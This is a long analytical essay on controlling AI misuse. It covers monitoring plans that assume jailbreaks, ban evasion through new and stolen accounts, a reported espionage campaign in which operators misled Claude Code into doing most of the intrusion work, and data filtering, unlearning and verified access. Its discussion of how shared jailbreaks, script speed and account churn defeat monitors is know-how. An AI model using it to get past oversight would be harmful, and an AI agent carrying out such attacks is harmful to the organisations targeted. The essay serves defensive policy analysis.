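Providers often know too little about their users for these controls to work well. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all users because the company could not reliably tell which of them fell under a US government order based on nationality.

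Anyone with enough accounts can easily evade rate limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Anthropic alleges, the Chinese company Moonshot AI passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, a rate that no practical limit would stop. Moonshot allegedly wanted to answer its customers with Claude and collect training data, but a fraudster could spread requests over many accounts in the same way.

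Referral to the police can fail even when detection works. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user's account, staff reviewed it, and the company banned the user. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said it had not gone to the police because it had seen no "credible and imminent planning". About eight months later, the user allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). A ban removes someone from only one product and leaves them free to act without it. The case does not show that ChatGPT helped with the attack, or that a report to the police would have prevented it.

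### A plan that tolerates jailbreaks

Imperfect controls might still prevent a catastrophe if an attacker has to evade them often enough. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, made this argument in their 2024 essay *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. They assume that attackers can jailbreak AI models, and ask how a company could still offer the models to customers safely.

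Greenblatt and Shlegeris's main example is a small group that wants to build a biological weapon but has no top experts. AI would help by giving the group many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. They therefore assume that the group would need at least hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands.

Under their plan, the company removes biology data from the training of its main model and checks that the model contains little information about the subject. Customers who need help with biology submit identification such as a passport and pay perhaps five times as much to use a separate model. Several AI monitors check the questions and answers, and specialists read the most suspicious ones. If the specialists find evidence of bioterrorism, the company permanently bans the user and reports them to the FBI. It also bans anyone it catches trying to jailbreak the model.

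Removing the biology data limits the model's capabilities, so the plan does not rely solely on controls on individual users. Those controls protect only the separate biology model.

To show how unreliable the monitors could be, Greenblatt and Shlegeris suppose that specialists can read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries and that the weapon takes 100 queries. The monitors pick out each dangerous query with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the user before they finish is

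$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

This is the same at-least-one formula that favoured people searching for a jailbreak. Here it favours the provider, because the attacker has to escape all 100 times.

The result depends on the 100 chances being independent. Suppose that 5% of attackers use a method that the monitors always notice, and 95% use one that they never notice. The average chance of catching a query is still 5%, but the chance of catching a given attacker is now also 5%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that their plan fails against someone who can consistently get past the monitors. They propose making this difficult by using a variety of monitors. Some might see only the question and others only the answer, and the company could choose at random which ones to apply. An attacker would also have little opportunity to practise, since every failed attempt risks a ban.

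The specialists must also recognise a dangerous query when they read one. If the biology model received a million queries a day, they would have to read 1,000, nearly all of them harmless. If they recognised only half of the dangerous ones, the chance of catching the user would fall from 99.4% to 92%.

Critics of the plan have pointed out that it still relies on automated monitors, so weak monitors make it more expensive or less effective. If staff read every message instead, at 15 seconds per message and $10 an hour, reading 300 messages a month from one user would cost $12.50, most of the price of a $20 subscription.

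Another objection is that biologists doing legitimate work would choose a competitor that watched them less closely. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per query, a harmless user who sent 100 queries would have a 9.5% chance that a stranger read at least one of them. A false alarm would lead to a ban only if the specialist also made a mistake, but many customers would still dislike the loss of privacy. This objection is weaker if every company with a comparable model has to monitor its users as closely.

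When Greenblatt and Shlegeris published the plan, no company had publicly tested anything like it. They proposed asking teams of biology and AI experts to attempt about 50 varied dangerous queries, and relying on the plan only if the provider would almost certainly catch them.

### Two hundred people with one method

Even a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker may not be enough if there are many attackers. Greenblatt and Shlegeris raise this objection themselves, with the example of more than 200 people trying to build weapons. They do not calculate the risk, but by their figures, if 200 people try independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one escapes, and an average of 1.2 would escape.

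Under the plan, the company should react to the first cases. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company would have to shut down the biology model or make its monitoring much more reliable. With a 5% chance of catching each query, the fourth catch comes after an average of 80 queries. If all 200 people started together, that would be less than one query each, so a quick shutdown would stop nearly everyone. Shutting down the model is a capability limit, which the plan reserves in case the per-actor controls fail.

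The calculation for independent users also leaves out that people who copy a method tend to fail or succeed together. As an extension that is not in the essay, suppose that all 200 people use the same jailbreak, and that it reduces the chance of catching each query from 5% to 0.5%. Each person then escapes over 100 queries with probability 0.995^100, or 61%, so about 121 of the 200 would finish if the provider dealt with each of them separately.

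But once the provider catches one person and recognises the shared method, it can search its logs for others who have used it, ban them and block further use. At 0.5% per query, the first catch comes after 200 queries on average. If everyone started together and worked at the same speed, each of the 200 people would by then have sent only one of their 100 queries. The first catch could take longer, but there is a 95% chance of at least one within 600 queries, or three per person.

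The worst order for the provider is one in which each person finishes before the next begins. On average, about 1.5 people would then finish before the first catch, since

$$\frac{0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 1.5$$

This is still far fewer than 121. For fraud, stopping all but one or two of 200 people would be an excellent result. For a biological weapon, the same result is less reassuring, because the first person has a 61% chance of getting all the help they wanted. That person would still have to build the weapon, but the provider could no longer stop them by closing their account.

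### Where the reply fails

Catching one user and then searching for the others works only if the harm takes many queries. The table applies the same formula to smaller numbers.

| Dangerous queries needed | Chance of catching the user at 5% per query | Chance at 0.5% per query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% |
| 30 | 79% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |

Greenblatt and Shlegeris consider whether one to 30 queries could be dangerous, for example if a model occasionally had a very good idea. They doubt that so few queries would help much with bioterrorism, but concede that the disagreement may depend on this point. Critics reply that this will become less safe to assume as models improve. A model better than any human expert might do most of the work in a few answers, and it would attract states, which can hire human experts but not superhuman ones. The plan therefore seems more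 convincing for models that teach users over many queries than for models that can produce a finished design.

Variants can also prevent the provider from connecting one user with another. Suppose the 200 people use 20 versions of the jailbreak, ten people to each, and catching someone who uses one version does not help the provider find people who use the others. In the worst order, about 31 people would finish, compared with 1.5 if they all used the same version. If everyone had their own version, the number would return to 121. But people often copy a text unchanged, as players mostly did in Tensor Trust, and a provider can easily search for exact copies.

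If a provider reviews cases slowly, people have time to finish their projects. Suppose each person sends ten queries a day and needs ten days to finish. The monitors would probably catch the first person within hours, and a provider that took three days to review the case and search its logs would still find most people less than a third of the way through. But software can send 100 queries in minutes, and then even a one-day review comes too late. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest pausing users who have many flagged queries awaiting review. This would help against a script if the monitors had flagged enough of its queries.

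The most serious practical weakness is that people can get new accounts. Suppose a banned user loses only the account, and the provider cannot recognise them when they return. Someone who sends 100 queries at a 5% catch rate can expect about five bans, so they need about six accounts. At 0.5%, one or two accounts are usually enough. The 99.4% is then only the chance that a user loses at least one account before finishing.

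Anthropic describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more transmissible. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and the research could also contribute to vaccines. Anthropic investigated, banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that connected the platform to Claude. The bans worked poorly, because the operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

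Large organisations can prepare for bans. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company Alibaba was collecting training data through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and, when Anthropic banned them, quickly moved its traffic to a second set. An individual who wanted help with a crime would have far fewer accounts, but could rent access from people who run networks of them.

Stolen accounts defeat identity checks because the person who passed the check is not the person using the account. Storm-2139, which Microsoft sued, used login keys stolen from Microsoft's customers. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media organisations spent a month using only keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed the activity with the owners' legitimate traffic.

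Log searches also cannot cover business customers with zero-data-retention arrangements, because the provider does not keep their conversations. The covert platform used a service with such an arrangement to hide what its users were asking, and they continued to reach Claude through it after the bans.

Where Anthropic has records, it can search them. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. This search was harder than finding everyone who pasted a particular jailbreak, because staff had to judge the purpose of the research.

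None of this applies to open-weight models, which Greenblatt and Shlegeris exclude from their plan. They suggest withholding the parameters of models that make biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until defences are strong enough or other parts of building the weapons are difficult enough.

### Computer crime and the 2025 espionage campaign

For computer crime, Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept much less reliable monitoring. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that is not far better than they are does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. They suggest that keeping criminal queries below 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, which implies about $1,000 of damage per query. The main model would probably have to be capable of computer crime, so the company could not confine the capability to a separate model. The company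 might also be unable to check every customer's identity, but it could require such checks if its estimate of the total damage grew too large.

Automation makes 100,000 queries a less generous allowance than it may have seemed in 2024. An AI agent that makes two requests a second reaches that number in about 14 hours. Many of an agent's requests accomplish very little, so they are not equivalent to a human hacker's questions. Still, a provider that reviews suspicious activity once a week could miss a whole attack.

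Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack in which an AI system made several requests a second at its busiest. Anthropic attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

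The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so its safety training did not prevent the attack. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, after the sustained activity triggered its monitoring. This supports the idea that an attacker who needs many requests has many chances to be noticed, even after jailbreaking the model.

The detection still came too late for some victims. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which the group had collected passwords and extracted data. The group also appears to have given other teams its access to some networks, and those teams could continue without Claude. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the group had worked before the company noticed.

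Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Some later attacks took less than ten days. Anthropic reports that in 2026 one criminal group used the same approach against about 30 AI companies in about four days, and another attacker went from first access to bulk theft in hours.

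GTG-1002 was also hard to distinguish by the kinds of requests it made. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used a standard catalogue of hacking techniques to analyse 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques and GTG-1002 for 30, but several accounts that the paper rated as low risk had used it for more than 30. GTG-1002's distinguishing feature was software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. Anthropic has since begun to develop ways of detecting this.

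The 832 bans are evidence that Anthropic finds a good deal of misuse, but nobody knows how many accounts it missed, so the share it finds is unknown. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the banned accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic predicted in November 2025 that the group's techniques would spread. In its September 2026 report, it concluded that the operating model "has now proliferated across every class of actors" it investigated. The examples include a Russian espionage operation, criminals who stole data for ransom, and the activist who worked alone to attack political parties.

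This is good evidence that similar attacks became more common within a year, but weaker evidence that the later attackers copied GTG-1002. Anthropic does not trace any of the later operations back to it. Some attackers built their own systems, while others downloaded public software that does much of the same work. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases to describe, and it sees only attacks that use its own models.

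Banning GTG-1002's accounts could not have stopped the attackers, whether or not they copied GTG-1002. Much of what an attacker needs to repeat such a campaign is ordinary software that runs on the attacker's own machines. After a ban, that software can still send requests through another account or to another company's model. A provider therefore has to recognise the pattern of activity each time it appears, rather than rely on having banned the people who first used it.

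### Approving users in advance

Some developers vet users before giving them a dangerous capability, to avoid having to pursue them after misuse. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a selected group of companies access to a preview of Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was concerned the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. The programme, Project Glasswing, lets defenders look for flaws in important software before attackers have a comparable tool.

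The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join. The first 50 or so partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic kept the restriction for later versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to Mythos 5.1 as limited to "a small set of vetted organizations".

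Approved partners face fewer obstacles than the public does with other models. According to *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation, classifiers monitor the partners' use of Mythos Preview for signs of misuse but do not block their requests. Anthropic therefore relies on knowing who the users are and being able to act against them. But anyone who takes over a partner's account can use the model's capabilities without a jailbreak, which makes the accounts worth stealing.

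At least one group has tried to get such access. The criminals who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days tried more than a dozen ways to get a pre-release Claude model, and Anthropic reports that none worked. It also found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models between December 2025 and August 2026. These findings are encouraging, but they come from the company itself and cover only what it could detect. Fable was available to the public with strong safeguards, so vetting users cannot explain why Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on it.

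OpenAI admits many more kinds of user. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity verification, and later added tiers for people who proved that they worked in cyber defence. The programme is now called Daybreak. In November 2026 OpenAI described the following levels.

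| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Ordinary users | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions |
| Refusals by GPT-6 Sol | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| Refusals by GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

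Several of Daybreak's rules address ways that other controls have failed. Individuals must verify their identity and use a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through their own software must connect from an approved network address, which makes a stolen login key less useful. OpenAI forbids approved users to resell their access or pass it on to customers, and approval does not include zero data retention. In its description of the programme, OpenAI does not say how many applicants it rejects or how often approved users break the rules, so it is hard to judge how well the programme works.

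Vetting users works better than request-level safeguards when the same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it. Two of Anthropic's biology cases involved research on venoms and toxins, which could lead to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because it was designed to keep novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic eventually banned the users for evading its regional restrictions. It concluded that classifiers cannot allow the beneficial research while preventing the harmful kind, and that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users.

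But an identity check would not have settled those cases either. The users were working scientists in state-supported research programmes. A passport would have confirmed who they were without revealing what the state wanted from their work. To decide whether to trust them, a provider would also have to judge their institutions and governments, about which it may have little reliable information.

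## Limits on the capability itself

The six-premise argument goes too far in concluding that only limits on the capability itself will hold down the total harm. On a model that its developer hosts, such a limit protects against jailbreaks in a way that no refusal or classifier can, because a jailbreak cannot elicit a capability the model lacks. But the limit also takes the capability away from people with good uses for it. On an open-weight model, undoing even the most durable kind of limit may cost less than $100 in computing, after which anyone can copy the result.

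### When a limit is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, divide misuse into stages that they call the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the capabilities needed to cause harm and misuses them, the misuse harms somebody, and other people respond. Society can intervene at any stage. For example, a developer can stop its model from producing fake sexual images, a social network can find and remove them, and a court can punish whoever made them. Early interventions tend to be blunter because nobody yet knows what the user will do with the output.

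Almost any intervention against misuse also hinders some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They suggest judging it by multiplying two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{harm from misuse}}{\text{value of legitimate use}} \times \frac{\text{percentage cut in harm}}{\text{percentage cut in value}}$$

The paper calls the left-hand factor the Value Ratio and the right-hand one the Targetedness Ratio. (One sentence in the paper inverts the second ratio, but the paper's formula matches the version here.) Their product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so an intervention does more good than harm if the product is above 1.

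Suppose a model does $1 billion of useful work a year and causes $10 million of harm through misuse. A limit that prevents 90% of the harm but also 5% of the useful work would prevent $9 million of harm and lose $50 million of useful work, so its score would be 0.01 × 18, or 0.18. If the developer could reduce the loss to 0.5% of the useful work, the score would rise to 1.8.

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's summary of the paper, lists three conditions that favour intervening on capabilities: the harm from misuse is especially large, other measures do too little on their own, and the restriction can spare most legitimate use. The sixth premise covers only the second condition, so a critic could accept all six premises and still reject a limit because it would block too much legitimate use. A limit on spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message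 for one particular victim, could face this objection. Such a message can look just like an honest marketing email, so a model that could not write such messages would probably also be bad at writing marketing emails. By contrast, a limit on DeepNude, an app built to remove people's clothes from photographs, would sacrifice little of legitimate value.

Anderljung and Hazell's "capabilities interventions" include capability limits as defined here, but also rules about who may use a system and filters on what it produces. For drug-discovery models that could also design poisons, they suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, blocking highly toxic outputs, and approving researchers who need those outputs. These measures combine a request-level safeguard with a per-actor control. Their argument supports acting early in the chain, but it does not show that this requires limiting the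 capability itself.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous subject by removing texts about it before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They had another AI model compile a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two of the keywords, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. A weaker version passed the documents flagged in the final stage to a classifier and dropped only 5.0% of that stage's documents. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

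The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of knowledge related to biological threats, but about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, in 10,000 steps, or small adjustments to the model's parameters. They report that the filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models with earlier safeguards, which people can consistently undo within several hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text undid one of the rival safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

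The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the summary of a particular scientific paper, and the models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking, a technique applied after training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

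O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if someone can find the text and read it themselves. This is fair for a model that only picks an answer out of a summary. The argument is weaker for a much more capable model, which might combine dozens of papers into something that someone reading them could not have worked out.

The retraining result is also weaker than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) interprets the 10,000 steps as roughly the number needed to recover the lost performance, and estimates that one such run costs about $50.

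That price applies only if the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text may be the real obstacle. The documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material is fairly harmless, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. That is a serious barrier for a lone amateur, but only one person has to overcome it. If someone spent $50,000 restoring an open-weight model and 1,000 others downloaded it, the cost would be $50 per download.

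For some specialised models, the data that filtering removes are freely available. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences and that biologists use to predict how mutations affect proteins. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. As size increased, the filtered models' predictions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins, so the filter was well targeted. However, retraining on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored even the largest model's performance for less than $80. The tests measured how well the models predict the effects of mutations, so they don't show how dangerous a restored model would be.

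Filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities. An unfiltered model needed one seven-thousandth of the training compute to match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

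That experiment also shows how filtering can hurt legitimate users. The filtered models became slightly worse at biology and scored close to chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams, so a doctor would have no use for them. The legitimate users hurt by filtering out dangerous biology are mostly virologists and vaccine researchers.

Imprecise filters make this problem worse by removing harmless documents too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless. General tests showed no damage from losing these texts, but the models were not competitive with others of their size, and a stronger model might have made more use of the missing texts.

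Filtering also works much better against some harms than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. Most fraud requires no rare facts, and Grok needed no rare skill to alter a picture to show someone in a bikini. Developers of image models have removed explicit pictures from their training data, but a model can learn what swimwear looks like from ordinary holiday photographs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the reliable removal of a model's ability to undress people in pictures as a research topic.

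### Removing knowledge after training

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. It is much cheaper than training a new model, and developers can use it when they discover a danger late. But most unlearning seems to hide knowledge without removing it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model treated with one leading method. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports tests of several well-known methods on knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons. Some methods slowed relearning at gentle training settings, but none prevented it once the researchers had tried enough settings.

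Users of a hosted model usually can't retrain it freely, so unlearning is safer there. But Shilov and colleagues cite studies in which jailbreaks or reworded questions recovered the hidden knowledge. Where that happens, the supposed capability limit is no better than a trained refusal, because one person can find the wording and others can paste it.

Researchers have found two ways to make the removal last longer, both of which require more resources. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes one of them, which is to train another model to imitate the one that has unlearned, so that less of the hidden knowledge carries over. This takes far more computing than ordinary unlearning, although a developer who already planned to train such a model would need little extra computing.

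Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the model for the dangerous subject during training, then erase that part. They tested this with biology on a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia. Relearning the biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. Filtering articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment out of the training data also gave 92 million, and filtering out only biology gave 85 million. The technique preserved more general knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of biology, but it slowed the model's general learning by 6%. The developer also has to choose the subject before training starts, so the technique cannot be used on a model that is already trained.

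The advantage of filtering over unlearning varies considerably between experiments. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, undoing a filter took about seven times as much retraining as undoing the standard unlearning method. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with the same method and found a factor of 13 for removing tokens but only 1.5 for removing documents. These factors measure how much longer an attacker has to run a computer, and none of the filters removed the capability permanently.

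### Answering with a weaker model

A provider can pass a risky request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. A classifier determines which model answers. A harmless user whom the classifier flags by mistake still gets an answer, though a worse one, so the provider can flag more requests than it could if it refused each one.

Only the weaker model is limited, so a jailbreak that gets past the classifier reaches the stronger model's full capability, and other people can copy that jailbreak. The arrangement is therefore a request-level safeguard with a milder penalty for false alarms. It becomes a capability limit for some users only if the provider assigns the weaker model by account, so that no wording of a request can reach the stronger one.

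### Keeping a model back

Withholding a model blocks every attack that works through prompts, so attackers would have to steal the parameters or an insider's account. It also deprives the public of all the model's legitimate uses. Anderljung and Hazell reserve this measure for systems designed to cause harm, and for a future in which dangerous capabilities often emerge unexpectedly.

A milder version is to offer the model only through the developer's servers and keep the parameters private. The developer loses some benefits of openness, such as independent research, but can still repair or withdraw the model, or publish the parameters later.

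A less obvious drawback of restricted release is that it makes a model's effects harder for outsiders to measure. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) discusses models that find security flaws, and compares Anthropic's small circle of partners for Claude Mythos with OpenAI's broader programme for verified defenders. When only a closed group can use a model, outsiders can't tell whether it has reduced the total work of securing software or only shifted work to the people who maintain it. They therefore lack the figures needed to judge whether withholding the model does more good than harm.

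### Attack and defence as one skill

Computer security is the hardest case for a capability limit, because a person who can find a flaw in a program can either repair it or exploit it. A model trained without texts on the subject would be useless to both attackers and defenders. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering training data can limit capabilities as closely related as offensive hacking and defensive security.

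Defenders use the skill on a large scale, as the first Mythos partners did. A limit that applied to everyone would have kept those partners from finding flaws that an attacker with another model could then have discovered.

The usual reply is to give defenders the capability first, or to give it only to approved defenders, since nobody can separate attackers from defenders by skill. This is a good reply, but it gives up the original conclusion by replacing a limit on the capability with a control on who gets it and when.

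Limits are easier to justify in biology than in hacking, because the dangerous knowledge is rarer and fewer people need it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimates that only 0.85% of requests to one company's models concern pathogens. A limit on pathogen biology might prevent a catastrophe and would affect little useful work, while a limit on hacking would affect the large security industry that protects everyone else.

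### What the delay is worth

Another objection is that one developer's restraint achieves little if others soon reach the same capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from its earlier estimate of three months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. These figures combine many kinds of test. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

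A general lag does not establish when a particular dangerous skill will become available. If the developers of open-weight models filtered their biology data, their models could catch up on programming and mathematics but still lack knowledge of virology. However, nearly all of these developers would have to filter their data, because one capable open-weight model trained without a filter would be enough to make the skill available to everyone.

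Sometimes there is hardly any lag to exploit. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who used a drug-discovery model to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours on a 2015 laptop. The researchers had built the model from public data and software, so withholding it would not have stopped anyone with similar training. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restrictions are still worthwhile if they reduce the number of people who can do the same. They add that measures outside AI, such as requiring custom chemical manufacturers to screen orders, probably matter more.

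Even when a limit does delay attackers, critics say that it buys time and not safety. Whether they are right depends on what defenders do with the time. Imagine a capability that would cause 100 units of harm a month if attackers got it today, and suppose that defenders who have it can repair enough to halve that rate every three months. If attackers get it *L* months after the defenders, the total harm is

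$$H = \int_L^\infty 100 \cdot 2^{-t/3}\,dt = \frac{300}{\ln 2}\,2^{-L/3}$$

With no head start, the total harm is about 433 units. A four-month head start reduces it to about 172, and a six-month one to about 108. But if the defenders do nothing until the attackers arrive, a delay of any length only postpones the harm, and the total is still about 433.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same delay may help a great deal in one field and little in another. Developers can patch software within weeks, though many users are slow to install the patches. Preparing for a new disease takes far longer than four months, so a short delay helps only if preparations are already under way. The Singapore Consensus names worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders as one way to give defenders an advantage. Once in place, such screening would hinder attackers whichever AI model they used.

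Controlling the data needed to reverse a filter could lengthen the delay. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models predicted a virus family's proteins well only after training on that family, and learned little about it from other families. Someone who could not get data for the most dangerous viruses would therefore have trouble restoring the lost ability. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes tiers of protection for such data, including hardware keys, caps on how much a user can retrieve, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and secure facilities where scientists can analyse data without taking copies away. Most of these are per-actor controls, so the limit on the model's capability would last only as long as the controls on the people who use the data. These measures would also not restrict access to sequences that are already public.

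### Opening the capability to verified users

Wybitul's proposal would limit a capability for most people but give a few access to it. It concerns requests that could be harmless or harmful depending on who makes them, such as a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous. A person can also split an obviously harmful question into a series of ordinary-looking ones, and current safeguards may let each one through.

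Under the proposal, the provider refuses these requests by default. Experts sort a field's sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each requires. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, laboratory protocols for editing genes require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a certificate in biosafety. Existing services can check an identity for less than $2. When the model begins to answer, the system determines the answer's category and whether the user has the right credentials. If the user lacks them, the system can refuse and explain which proof is missing or, in doubtful cases, answer and keep a closer record.

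Wybitul argues that the burden on legitimate users would be small. Even a crude system that required verification for every request about pathogens would affect only the 0.85%, and a scientist would not have to verify again for each question. If the provider required proof only for requests that it now refuses, legitimate users could only gain. But safety could still suffer, because someone using an account stolen from a certified biologist could get answers that the provider now refuses to give anyone.

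How well the proposal resists jailbreaks depends on how the provider enforces it. Wybitul considers three designs.

| Design | What an unverified user could get with a jailbreak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each level of access | Only what that user's own model knows | The provider may have to train and run dozens of models |
| One model with a removable module for each sensitive subject | Little from a module that stays switched off | In 2025 the design was only a theory |
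| A classifier that checks the answers of one full model | Everything, if the jailbreak also gets past the classifier | The classifier is often less capable than the model it checks |

The classifier is the most practical of these today, but it leaves the capability in the model that every user can access, so a copied jailbreak could still defeat it. The other two designs keep the knowledge out of the model that unverified users can access, so a jailbreak shared among thousands of them would not work. Attackers would instead have to share access to verified accounts, which are scarcer than text and easier to shut off.

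Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, have since built a version with removable modules. During training, text on each sensitive subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. The provider can then switch modules on or off for each user. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module off, the model performed about as poorly on that subject as one trained on filtered data. With the module on, the model performed about as well as one trained separately for the purpose. Producing five combinations of capabilities took a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models.

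Giving the module only to approved defenders could partly solve the problem of attack and defence in computer security. The evidence is still thin. The largest model in the study, at 5 billion parameters, was much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Roland and colleagues also tested whether retraining would restore the missing knowledge, but they used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of it. This hardly matters for a hosted model, because users cannot retrain it freely. If a developer released the model openly without its virology module, it would matter as much as it does for filtering.

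Verified access therefore avoids many of the drawbacks of a capability limit and makes copied prompts less useful, but it still has the weaknesses of per-actor controls. The users of the covert platform that resold access to Claude were life scientists, and some of them could presumably have produced a genuine certificate. *BioTIER* (2026), which sorts biological requests by risk, lists credential sharing and the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles.

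The paper recommends removing the most dangerous category of material from the training data and refusing it to everyone except researchers who check that the removal has worked. Verified scientists supervised by their institutions would have access to a less dangerous category, and everything harmless would stay open. A stolen account would then expose only the middle category, provided that the filter had caught everything more dangerous and nobody supplied the missing texts in the prompt.

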